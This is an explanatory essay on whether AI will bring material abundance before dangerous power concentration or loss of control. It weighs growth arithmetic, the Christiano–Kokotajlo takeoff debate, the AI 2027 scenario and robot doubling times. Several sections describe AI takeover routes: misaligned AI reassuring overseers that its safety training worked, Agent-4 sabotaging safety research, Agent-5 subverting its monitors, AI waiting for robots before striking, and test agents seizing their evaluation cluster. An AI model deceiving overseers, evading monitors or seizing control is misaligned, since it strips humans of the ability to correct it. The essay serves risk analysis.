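# Will AI bring material abundance before it brings dangerous concentrations of power?

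## What does it mean for abundance to come before danger?

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day do most of the mental work that people now do, and later much of the physical work. Researchers who take that prospect seriously tend to expect it to create great wealth. Many also see a risk that a handful of people, or the AI systems themselves, will gain control over the world. If AI brings both wealth and this concentration of power, the order would matter. A population that is already rich might respond to the danger differently from one that is still poor, and whoever gains power early could decide who gets the wealth.

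Works that describe the abundance AI could bring often warn of its dangers too. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring about a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They think this could produce enough wealth to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy. They also list dangers along the way, including new weapons and a takeover by AI systems or by the people who control them.

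### Capacity and receipt

*Material abundance* means enough output per person that everyone could live comfortably, whether or not everyone does. *Shared abundance* means material abundance that people receive and cannot easily be deprived of. Someone who lives well on a monthly payment that a company could cancel does not have shared abundance.

The world already produces far more per person than most people receive. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts *gross world product*, the total value of goods and services produced in the world in a year, at $210.3 trillion for 2025. This figure is at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in poor countries. Divided among about 8.2 billion people, it comes to roughly $25,700 each, or about $70 a day. That matches the $25,704 in World Report Now's *GDP per capita, PPP by country*, a ranking built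 on World Bank data. Yet 85% of the world's people lived on less than $30 a day, according to Our World in Data's *How much economic growth is necessary to reduce global poverty substantially?* (2021). The comparison is loose, because the $30 figure uses older prices and because output includes investment and public spending that never pass through household budgets. Even so, most people live on far less than an equal share.

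A richer world would not necessarily close the gap. Our World in Data points out that most rich countries spend less on foreign aid than the United Nations target of 0.7% of their output. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the gains from an AI boom could be narrowly shared. They add that governments might also hold down total output, for instance where entrenched interests oppose AI-driven growth.

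### How long a tenfold rise takes

To date the arrival of abundance, we need to put a number on "comfortably." A convenient one is a tenfold rise in world output per person, from about $25,700 to about $257,000 a year. No country has reached that level. Minfin's *Найбагатші країни світу у 2026 році* (2026), a Ukrainian news site's summary of IMF forecasts, lists Liechtenstein first at $195,400 and puts the United States at $94,400. A person who now receives exactly the average share would go from about $70 a day to about $700, or 2.7 times the American average. These figures measure output, and Minfin warns against reading them as income. Ireland, for example, ranks third largely because multinational companies book assets and intellectual property there.

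The same tenfold rise would mean much less for the poor. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. If everyone's income rose tenfold and its distribution stayed the same, those people would still have less than $30 a day. Less growth could be enough if income were shared more equally. Max Roser of Our World in Data calculated that, even with a massive reduction in inequality, the world economy must grow at least fivefold to substantially reduce poverty, measured at $30 a day.

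How long this takes depends on compound growth. If output per person grows by a fraction *g* each year, it rises tenfold in ln 10 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Annual growth in output per person | Twofold | Fivefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 81 years | 116 years |
| 7.2% | 10 years | 23 years | 33 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 6.1 years | 8.8 years |
| 100% (output doubles yearly) | 1 year | 2.3 years | 3.3 years |

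The top row is close to the world's current growth rate. According to the IMF, output per person grew by 1.6% in advanced economies in 2025 and by 3.4% in emerging and developing ones. At those rates, a tenfold rise would take about 145 years in advanced economies and 69 years in the others. The times in the lower rows exclude the years it would take for growth to reach those faster rates.

Much of the discussion of how growth could get that high begins with an *intelligence explosion*, which is rapid growth of AI ability because AI does the research that improves AI. In a *software-only intelligence explosion*, the gains come from better algorithms on a roughly fixed stock of chips. But greater AI ability does not by itself produce physical goods such as houses. Kirgis (2026), in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, quotes AI leaders' promises of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter"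 and "intelligence too cheap to meter", and remarks that physical constraints remain. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress to more than double average incomes. If that happened within a decade, growth would run somewhat above 7% a year, which is extraordinary by historical standards, but incomes would still rise far less than tenfold.

The bottom rows require an *industrial explosion*, in which physical production grows rapidly because machines build more and better machines. The key measure is the *robot doubling time*, the time a stock of robots and factories would take to build an equal stock. If machines do the physical work, the economy can double every year only if the robot doubling time is about a year or less.

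### Power concentration and loss of control

"Danger" covers two outcomes. *Power concentration* means a small group of people, with AI systems serving their goals, gaining control that others can no longer check or reverse. *Loss of control* means AI systems pursuing their own goals in ways that humans can no longer correct.

Power is already unequal. Hadshar, writing for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the three richest men hold over $1 trillion between them and that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But Hadshar adds that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's output and no company earns as much as 1%. Others can therefore still push back, whereas in the outcome Hadshar fears, a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future.

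The two dangers share some causes, since an AI workforce capable of overpowering a government could do so for its own ends or for its owner's. But a remedy for one can fail to reduce the other, or even make it worse. One of Hadshar's examples is a military AI system trained to obey a head of state instead of the law. Its engineers have not lost control of it, but its obedience makes it useful for a coup.

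Loss of control need not involve a seizure of power either. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe scenarios, developed by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, in which people let AI systems run governments, cultures and economies because the systems do it better. Human influence gradually erodes in these scenarios, even though every step is voluntary.

### Four dates

Claims about what comes first are easier to compare once they refer to four dates:

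1. AI able to do most cognitive work arrives.
2. Economic growth visibly accelerates.
3. The world reaches material abundance.
4. People pass a *point of no return*, after which they have lost most of their ability to prevent a bad outcome, whether or not anyone notices.

Capable AI arrives when a system performs above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, a definition taken from MacAskill and Moorhouse. Firms may take years to make use of such a system. The *deployment lag* is the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide economic use. If the lag is long, the acceleration would come well after the arrival.

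The acceleration would be hard to identify from a single year's growth. World output grew by 6.7% in 2021, about twice the usual rate, but only because it had shrunk by 2.7% the year before. Several years well above the normal range would be better evidence, and so far there have been none. In October 2026 the IMF expected growth of 3.1% for the year, down from 3.5% in 2025 (*IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, The Korea Times, 2026). IMF economists said that the AI boom was offsetting damage from more expensive oil and gas, so AI can evidently add to growth for some time while the overall growth rate stays flat.

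No statistical office will record when power has become irreversibly concentrated, and a fictional scenario by Hadshar illustrates how hard that moment is to identify. In 2029 an American company, Apex AI, builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists. The government gathers the country's AI projects under a classified council, and Apex takes three of its nine seats. By 2032 AI companies supply most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its main rival, but the council's economic models predict that blocking it would cause a collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the American economy has tripled, other countries have stagnated, and the executives of the merged companies could seize control openly if they needed to.

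If the tripling dates from 2029, it implies growth of about 20% a year, a clear acceleration for the United States. American output per person would rise from today's $94,400 to about $283,000, passing the tenfold mark for the world average. The world as a whole would fall far short of that mark, because if at most a quarter of world output triples and the rest stands still, gross world product rises by at most half. The point of no return lies somewhere in those six years, perhaps on the day the merger proposal failed, but nobody in the story could have identified it. Hadshar calls the scenario very stylised. It gives no reason to think these events are likely, but it does show that fast growth, abundance inside one country and a lasting loss of power can overlap.

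Other orders are possible. In the hopeful one, capable AI arrives, growth speeds up, the world becomes rich, and the point of no return comes much later or never. In the bleakest, the point of no return comes before growth speeds up at all. Abundance could even come before capable AI, but at 2% growth that would take more than a century.

### The transition window and the safe capability range

The *economic transition* is the change from an economy run on human labour to one in which machines do most cognitive and physical work. The *transition window* begins when AI can do most cognitive work and ends when that change is complete. During the window, many of the factories, power plants and robots needed to complete the change are still being built. If a point of no return falls within the window, it could come before most people have seen much of the wealth.

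A short window leaves fewer years in which things can go wrong, but also less time to respond. A tenfold rise in 3.3 years would fit within one American presidential term. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this kind of speed by imagining that the technology of 1925 to 2025 had arrived on schedule, but everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The window is measured in years, while the *safe capability range* is measured in levels of AI ability. It covers the levels at which AI can create abundance but can't take control or hand it to a small group. The range exists only if *A*, the lowest level that suffices for abundance, is below *D*, the lowest level that suffices for taking control or handing it over.

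Abundance may not come before danger. Rapid industrial growth without human labour requires AI that can do research, plan far ahead and run large organisations with little supervision, and those abilities would also help in taking over a state. Replacing workers with machines makes goods cheaper, but it also removes the need to persuade workers that what they are doing is at least acceptable. Anyone who depends on a large workforce has to do this, and Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million.

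However, AI need not become equally good at everything. A company could in principle build systems that are excellent at running a warehouse but poor at strategy or persuasion. It is doubtful that progress will naturally follow this pattern. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to be fastest in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where much can be done through reasoning and simulation, and slower where research needs expensive or slow experiments. If so, AI seems likely to improve faster at hacking and planning than at construction.

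*D* can also change. Stronger institutions and better security raise it, because someone trying to seize power would then need more capable AI to succeed. Handing armies and ministries over to AI lowers it. Abundance requires wide deployment, so pursuing abundance could shrink the range.

Even if there is a range between *A* and *D*, developers may cross it before abundance can be built. Suppose building abundance takes nine years, as it would at 30% growth, and developers go from *A* to *D* in two years. Danger then arrives first unless somebody deliberately holds AI at a level in between.

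### Two questions that people run together

Whether abundance or danger will come first is a descriptive question, which evidence about technology, growth and politics can help answer. Whether abundance must come first for things to go well is a normative question, and the answer depends on what a good outcome requires. Answering one question does not settle the other. Someone could show that danger will probably arrive early without showing that the result must be bad. Similarly, even if having wealth first would protect people, it might not come in time.

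MacAskill and Moorhouse make a version of the normative case. They argue that richer societies spend more on safety, so society would behave more cautiously if people could capture more of the wealth from advanced AI before the technology poses catastrophic risks. They also argue that when the possible gains are enormous, leaders who understand what is coming might care more about managing the change well and less about grabbing a slightly larger share. This second effect depends on expecting abundance, so it could operate before any of the wealth exists.

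Some people would deny that the order matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a common view that everything depends on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. On this view, humanity permanently loses power if alignment fails, and AI solves the remaining problems, including poverty, if it succeeds, so it makes little difference whether people are rich beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this view because some challenges will arrive before there is any aligned superintelligence to help with them, and because some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only in advance. But their objection doesn't imply that wealth must come first. The parties to an agreement to share power must still have some power to bargain with, but they could sign it while the world is no richer than it is today.

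## Could control be lost before economic growth speeds up?

The answer depends partly on how suddenly AI transforms the world, a process that researchers call *takeoff*. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes takeoff as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days, but it was unclear when a takeoff starts and ends. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested a test based on world output instead. By his definition, output in a slow takeoff doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano expected a slow takeoff in this sense, and also expected output to double over a complete eight-year period before it first doubled within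 two years.

Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by today's standards. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, or 2.8% growth a year. Doubling in eight years takes 9% a year, and doubling in four takes 19%. If Christiano is right, average output per person would roughly double, from $25,700 to more than $50,000, before the economy entered its fastest phase. People would certainly notice that increase, though it is far less than a tenfold rise.

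### Why growth might come first

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a very powerful one. As Astral Codex Ten explains it, whoever can build something impressive could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that version would still be impressive. Companies would have good reason to sell it. So AI that could make the economy grow by perhaps 50% a year would come before AI that could make it grow by 100%, and Christiano thought the gap would be years rather than months.

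Christiano also treated economic output as an indicator of other large effects, including military advantages. If an AI could defeat an army, earlier, weaker AIs should already have been useful enough to make their owners a fortune. The most dangerous systems would then arrive in a world that was already alarmed and much richer.

How much warning would this give? *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes an economy in which AI can replace human workers perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table shows the results with human output fixed at 1.

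| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. But growth in year 2 is about the same as world growth in the 2021 recovery. Only growth in years 3 and 4 would be unmistakably abnormal, so even a slow takeoff might give about two years of clear warning before output doubled in a single year.

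### Two effects with separate delays

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo disputed the link between economic output and danger. He mainly argues that faster growth and a point of no return are both effects of advances in AI, and that neither has to cause the other. Each requires certain capabilities and follows them after its own delay.

Write *c* for the date when the necessary capabilities exist and *d* for the delay that follows. The point of no return comes first whenever

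*c*(no return) + *d*(no return) < *c*(growth) + *d*(growth).

Suppose that AI capable of speeding up the economy exists in 2028 but takes six years to spread, so growth picks up in 2034. AI capable of ending human control arrives in 2031 but takes only one year to do so. Humans then lose control in 2032, two years before growth picks up. These dates are invented, but they show a gap in Christiano's argument. The argument gives a reason to expect economically useful AI before dangerous AI, which concerns the two values of *c*. This settles whether growth or loss of control comes first only if the delays are similar or the head start is long.

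Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects control to be lost at the same time as growth speeds up must show that the two require closely related capabilities and involve similar delays. Kokotajlo also compares forecasting AI from economic trends to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperatures, which reverses cause and effect. Kokotajlo calls it "reasonably likely" that the point of no return will come before the acceleration, but says it could also come at the same time or years later.

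### How control could go first

The most familiar way for control to be lost first is a fast takeoff. The important skills may be so closely related that AI acquires them nearly all at once, going from being unable to do anything important to doing everything well and cheaply. Growth would then speed up shortly after the point of no return. Kokotajlo argues that if the skills arrive together, a fast takeoff is more likely and economic output is useless as a warning sign, but if they arrive separately, the dangerous ones might come before the lucrative ones.

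Control could also be lost first if AI becomes useful for gaining power while it is still too expensive for most jobs. New AI capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. To speed up the whole world economy, AI has to do many people's jobs for less than those people cost. But a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for a single brilliant AI adviser. That is $365 million a year, far more than an office worker costs, but a government could afford it.

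Politics and war can also move faster than industry. To raise world output, firms have to design products, test them, build factories and compete with established businesses that have already paid for their own factories. Kokotajlo notes that Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Many wars last longer, but an attacker can start with a modest advantage and use each gain to make further gains.

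A misaligned AI might gain control without conquest, by persuading the authorities that its safety training had worked and that people worried about AI takeover were paranoid. In 2020 these critics were, in Kokotajlo's description, "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos". Plenty of respected people would already be dismissing them as paranoid. Once the critics had lost the argument, the AI's position would improve with time. Misaligned AIs with conflicting goals would still share an interest in the critics losing, much as European empires fought each other while conquering other peoples.

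This route looks harder now than it did in 2020, because the critics are better known and so harder to discredit. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called a 10% risk of human extinction "a not unreasonable estimate", as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports. But an AI would only have to reassure the few people with the authority to shut it down.

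Growth could also stay flat because governments refuse to sell the technology. In a cold war between superpowers, most of the world's best AI research might remain secret, and the systems that could speed up the economy might be used for military or intelligence work instead. Economic output would then be a poor measure of what AI could do.

People could also lose control without any AI planning it. AI tools for persuasion could damage public reasoning so badly that people can no longer agree on what is dangerous or what to do about it. They would gradually lose the ability to prevent a bad outcome, and there might be no single event to report.

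Kokotajlo also mentions some possibilities in less detail. A company or government project that dismisses the risks might use fairly weak AI to persuade people that it should continue. Someone might use AI to cause a catastrophe, which could be easier than raising world growth. Research tools might improve so fast that laboratories build something much more dangerous before the first growth-boosting inventions have spread.

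Only one of these routes has to work, so the number of routes matters. But several of them depend on technology taking years to spread through the economy, and those would all become less likely if it spread quickly.

### Two scenarios that pull growth and takeoff apart

If output is a poor measure of takeoff, what should replace it? Kokotajlo proposes looking at the period before the first potential point of no return and asking five things about it:

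- whether there are smaller AI failures that people can learn from;
- whether the important AI systems differ from one another;
- whether people are widely alarmed;
- whether many projects share the lead;
- whether the world has already become strange.

The more of these are true, the slower the takeoff. Two scenarios show how this measure could disagree with Christiano's.

In one scenario, useful inventions such as robots and self-driving cars take years to spread. AI earns a lot of money in particular industries, there are plenty of warnings, and everyone is worried. Then a company builds a deceptive AI that only needs to neutralise its opponents. It does so before the older inventions have changed the growth figures. Soon afterwards AI research speeds up enormously, and world growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30% in between. Takeoff is slow in the sense that people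 have time to see it coming, but fast by Christiano's test.

In the other scenario, a government requisitions the country's major computing centres and works with a leading technology company to build an AI of roughly human ability that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The system is poor at recognising and handling objects but good at science and at predicting people, and it soon overcomes its opponents. The economy then grows as Christiano described, doubling in four years before it doubles in one, because the AI is expensive, short of computing power and still subject to some restrictions. This meets the test for a slow takeoff, and people grow rapidly richer for several years, even though they have already lost control.

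At $10,000 an hour, a working year of 2,000 hours would cost $20 million, about 210 times American output per person. If the price fell tenfold each year, that cost would fall to the level of output per person in a little over two years. A political takeover would have to succeed within roughly that time to come before mass automation, or sooner if prices fell faster.

### The European precedent

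Kokotajlo finds a historical parallel in European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They also dominated the oceans and held ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and world growth did not really pick up until around 1850. In the year 1000 nobody could have known whether one region's people and culture would dominate the world. By 1700, on Kokotajlo's reading, it was fairly clear which would, and other peoples could do little to change it.

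Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this comparison, because other cases might fit better and it isn't clear what would correspond to a failure of AI alignment. Perhaps the internet was the equivalent of the sailing ships, and AI is the equivalent of the steam engine.

Christiano objected more specifically, in the comments on the essay, that growth had already sped up by 1700. Christiano used population as a rough guide because reliable output figures for the period are scarce. The British population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39% between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76% between 1700 and 1820. Even the lowest of these rates was high by historical standards. If the world's population had grown at 0.14% a year from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have increased about 4,000-fold, whereas common estimates are closer to 50-fold.

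Kokotajlo replied that an observer of world output could first have recognised a new, faster era in about 1700, and that the point of no return had already passed by then. Christiano answered with a similar scenario on a shorter timescale for AI, in which American output would double in 15 years and then again in seven, and observers would be convinced that growth had sped up only at the end of the second doubling. He said this would not surprise him, and wondered whether they disagreed at all. Kokotajlo still thought a bigger gap between growth and loss of control was plausible, but conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported it less than the essay had suggested.

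I think we can rely on that concession only in part, because growth sped up in some of the conquering countries even though world averages didn't show it.

Someone watching only Britain would have had some warning. Kokotajlo agrees that output in the most advanced countries is a better guide than worldwide output, but thinks most of the essay's points still hold with that measure. The precedent also resembles power concentration more than loss of control.

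### Objections and replies

Kokotajlo answers three further objections in the essay. One is that output, though imperfect, is concrete and easy to measure. He thinks output is the wrong thing to define precisely, and would rather have a vague definition of the right thing.

Another objection is that major commercial uses of AI should come before disaster, and that the stock market value of AI companies might reveal them. Kokotajlo accepts that market value would be a significantly better measure than world output. Investors can react to expected profits, whereas output rises only when the goods and services exist.

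A harder objection is that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to end human control, so some acceleration should come first. Kokotajlo responds that growth speeds up only when AI automates an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30%, and that by then AI might well be able to do the tasks a takeover requires. The 30% is an assumption, and the danger depends heavily on which tasks AI learns first. If it learned to drive and clean first, people could become richer without much danger. It looks more likely to start with programming, research and persuasion, which could help it take over, because AI tends to improve fastest where it can learn through reasoning and simulation.

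In a later conversation with Kokotajlo, Christiano argued that AI products will take much less time to develop than past products did, so companies could deploy each system widely in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. That would shorten the delay before growth, which is central to the dispute. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but was not persuaded. As evidence on the other side, one reader of the essay noted that steam engines, electric motors and computers all forced firms into costly reorganisation, so a major new technology can even reduce output at first.

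Laws might also keep powerful AI from noticeably raising economic output. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises the possibility that governments will stop AI from transforming fields such as housing and medicine. Very capable systems could then exist for years without making everyone rich, and the same rules might do little to restrain an AI inside a laboratory.

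### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano has since become much more worried about the near future. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (September 2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, mainly because AI may soon do all the work of AI research. Within six months of that point, the field could make more progress in algorithms than it has in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Christiano describes the percentages as subjective beliefs rather than the results of a model.

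Christiano gave a starker warning in a November lecture, published in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He described a high risk of AI takeover within three years and compared the odds to a coin flip if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. In the next lecture, he saw material risk even within six to 18 months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

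These dates leave little time for a long period of enrichment first. If output grows by 3.1% in 2026, as the IMF expects, it would have to grow by an average of about 25% a year from 2027 to 2029 to double over the four years. Unless growth jumps almost immediately, a takeover by late 2029 would come before any four-year doubling of output was complete.

Some of Kokotajlo's five signs are already present, too. People are alarmed, and there has been at least one serious warning. Christiano and Wiblin describe an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. The agents did not try to take over anything larger, but the incident otherwise unfolded much as a takeover attempt might. World economic growth has stayed ordinary throughout, as in the scenario where warnings are plentiful and inventions spread slowly.

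### Why an AI might wait for the boom

AI's dependence on people is a good reason to expect economic growth before an *open* takeover. AI runs on chips in data centres, which need electricity, repairs and replacement parts. As long as people provide these, an AI that attacked them would cut off its own supply. It would do better to help them build robots and factories first, and that building would show up as economic growth.

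Control is lost before economic growth speeds up in *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025. They considered 2027 the most likely year for the arrival of AI with general human-level abilities, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The forecast has two endings. In the "race" ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds signs that Agent-4, the AI it uses for research, is working against it. A Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's.

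| Date in the story | What the public sees | What has happened to control |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | A leaked memo about Agent-4 and a public backlash | The committee could still stop Agent-4 but votes to continue |
| December 2027 | Impressive new apps and "ballooning" GDP | Humans probably have their last plausible chance to keep control |
| 2028 | Spectacular growth and, by the end of the year, a million new robots a month | Agent-5 has completely subverted the systems that monitor it |
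| 2029 | A peace deal, cures for most diseases and an end to poverty | The American and Chinese AIs have agreed on a joint successor with no rival |
| Mid-2030 | An attack with biological weapons | The AI takes over openly and kills almost everyone |

In *AI 2027*, about two and a half years pass between the last plausible chance and the attack. In December 2027 Agent-5 could attempt a coup, but people could probably still unplug it, so it gains influence by giving officials excellent advice. Its successor later waits because each additional month makes success more certain, and it strikes once it has enough robots. In reality, the length of such a wait would depend partly on the robot doubling time, which the story puts at about a year for a fully independent robot economy.

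Most of the wealth therefore arrives after people have lost control. In the story, they receive an "incredibly luxurious" basic income by late 2029. But this isn't shared abundance, because no one can stop the AI from taking the income away, which it does within a year.

*AI 2027* shows that the two claims are compatible: an AI may need an economic boom before it can act openly, and people may lose their chance to stop it before most of that boom has happened. The scenario is not a pure example of control being lost before growth speeds up, since GDP is already rising fast in December 2027. It also isn't independent support for Kokotajlo's essay, because Kokotajlo helped write both.

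In the story, the point of no return passes while the AI still depends on human workers. In principle, people could still cut off its power or refuse to build its factories. They don't, because the AI's advice is good, the money is generous and its critics have been wrong about every previous disaster. Their leverage is useful only if they know they need it. The AI also doesn't have to wait for robots to do all its physical work. In 2028, Agent-5 directs human construction workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses.

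The need for robots also gives less protection against other dangers. A person using AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe before a robot economy exists, and an AI that is indifferent to its own survival wouldn't need a robot economy to cause one either. Persuasion tools could ruin public debate without any new factories.

If control can be lost this quietly, we can't rely on growth figures to detect it. OpenBrain's warning comes from its own laboratory. Researchers there notice that Agent-4 does better on some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, which suggests it may have been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover surprisingly often. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, and the probes are known to raise false alarms. The safety team asks the company to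 stop using Agent-4 until the findings are understood, but loses the vote by two.

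## How quickly could machines build physical abundance?

An AI that depends on human workers needs robots to replace them, and a tenfold rise in output needs robots too. How soon either could happen depends on how fast machines can build more machines. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) tries to estimate that speed. Davidson and Hadshar call it a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions, but they show how they derived each number, so readers can see where the estimates are weak.

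### Why factories would lag behind software

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion, because AI will automate mental work before physical work. AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than manual labour. Office work also leaves documents, meeting notes and screen recordings that AI can learn from, while data on physical tasks is expensive to gather.

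Davidson and Hadshar expect physical growth to be slower at first than growth in computing and AI software. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less. For robots, they guess a doubling time of one to four years. A company that has trained an AI can run millions of copies at once, but it would need years to build millions of humanoid robots, even if it already had a perfect design.

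"The Industrial Explosion" describes three stages of industrial growth. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace those workers in factories that can build more factories, and finally atomic-scale machines do the building. People could choose to stop at any stage.

### Directing human workers

AI could raise physical output before anyone builds a capable robot. Workers would carry phones or other sensors, and AI would watch what they did, advise them in real time and improve the procedures of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three factors:

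- Individual workers become about twice as productive. In studies of mostly manual jobs, the very best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average.
- Firms become about three times as productive, because AI plans and organises them as well as the best firms today.
- The manual workforce doubles, as people whose office work is no longer useful take physical jobs.

The product is 12, which *The Industrial Explosion* rounds to 10. A summary of the paper suggests that this could happen within a few years. If that is right, the world could come close to material abundance without robots doing most of the work.

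That looks too optimistic. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 essay series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reports that in a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes only about a third of the spread to causes AI could remove, such as poor management, and the rest to pricing, location and measurement error. On those figures, better management would raise output by about a sixth instead of tripling it, and the product of the three factors would fall from 12 to less than 5.

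The doubling of the workforce is also doubtful. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so there are too few office workers to double the manual workforce. Workers also can't produce ten times as many goods without much more steel and electricity, however well AI directs them.

### The first robot doubling

Once machines can do all physical work, growth no longer depends on the number of human workers. A network of factories would produce parts for machines, which would produce parts for other machines, until the network had built a copy of everything it contained. No single robot would have to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the number of robots would first take to double. Both assume today's machinery and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

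One way to estimate how fast production could grow is to compare what factories produce with what they cost. If a billion-dollar factory turns out a billion dollars' worth of new factories and machines each year, the stock can double in a year. In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which gives a doubling time of about 2.1 years.

Davidson and Hadshar print both figures in billions, but they must mean trillions; the error doesn't affect the ratio. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts all private fixed assets at $66.4 trillion in 2022. It puts hotels and other accommodation alone at $579 billion, over a hundred times the printed figure for all of manufacturing.

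They then adjust the 2.1-year estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out the cost of labour. But autonomous factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their adjusted estimate is roughly a year or less. Even without these adjustments, compounding would cut the 2.1 years to 1.4 if every new machine went to work immediately, though some output would have to replace machines that wear out.

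The other way is to ask how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and is twice as productive as the average worker would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar consider this too simple. The price of a robot today covers only a small part of the factory's cost, because owners spread that cost over many years. If they now spread it over ten years but the number of robots must double in one, the factory cost per robot rises tenfold. Building a factory in weeks would also cost far more than building it in a year or two. These corrections lengthen the estimate to one or two years, and removing the cost of human mental labour brings it back to about a year.

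The paper's estimates of the doubling time are not entirely consistent. The main text gives "on the order of a year", while the appendix ends with "a few years", noting that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. Forecasts that use the one-year figure should also include a two-year case.

### How far growth could accelerate

The doubling time would stay the same if robots stayed equally hard to build, but manufacturers tend to get better at making things as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar assume that when a robot becomes half as expensive to make, the robot population grows twice as fast, so the speed-up depends on how many doublings it takes to halve the cost. It takes about three for the economy as a whole, two to ten for energy industries, and one to 2.5 for computer hardware. They settle on one to five for robots.

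Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the maximum speed. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. Both have brains and can respond flexibly to their surroundings, so they take days or weeks as the shortest doubling time for machines. Readers disagreed about this. One asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible replicator, given that vehicles can go faster than cheetahs. But machines may also double more slowly than fruit flies, because they would have to build chip factories.

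The earth also gets enough sunlight for robot production to accelerate for a long time. If each robot used 100 watts, about as much as a human body, 5% of that sunlight could power about 100 trillion robots. People had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when Davidson and Hadshar wrote, so the number could grow a billionfold before reaching that limit.

### From five million robots to 3.5 billion

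In 2025 the number of industrial robots reached a record five million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Building one robot for roughly every worker in the world would bring the total to 3.5 billion, a 700-fold increase, or about 9.5 doublings.

With a constant doubling time of one year, this takes 9.5 years. If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, it takes 5.3 years. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 1.5 years, the next three take nine months, and the remaining 0.45 of a doubling takes about three weeks.

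| Change in the doubling time | First doubling takes 1 year | First doubling takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 years | 18.9 years |
| Halves after every five doublings | 7.2 years | 14.5 years |
| Halves after every three doublings | 5.3 years | 10.6 years |
| Halves after every doubling | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |

The bottom row is hard to believe because, if the doubling time for robots starts at one year, it ends at less than a day. By contrast, the stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025, and at that rate the same increase would take 76 years.

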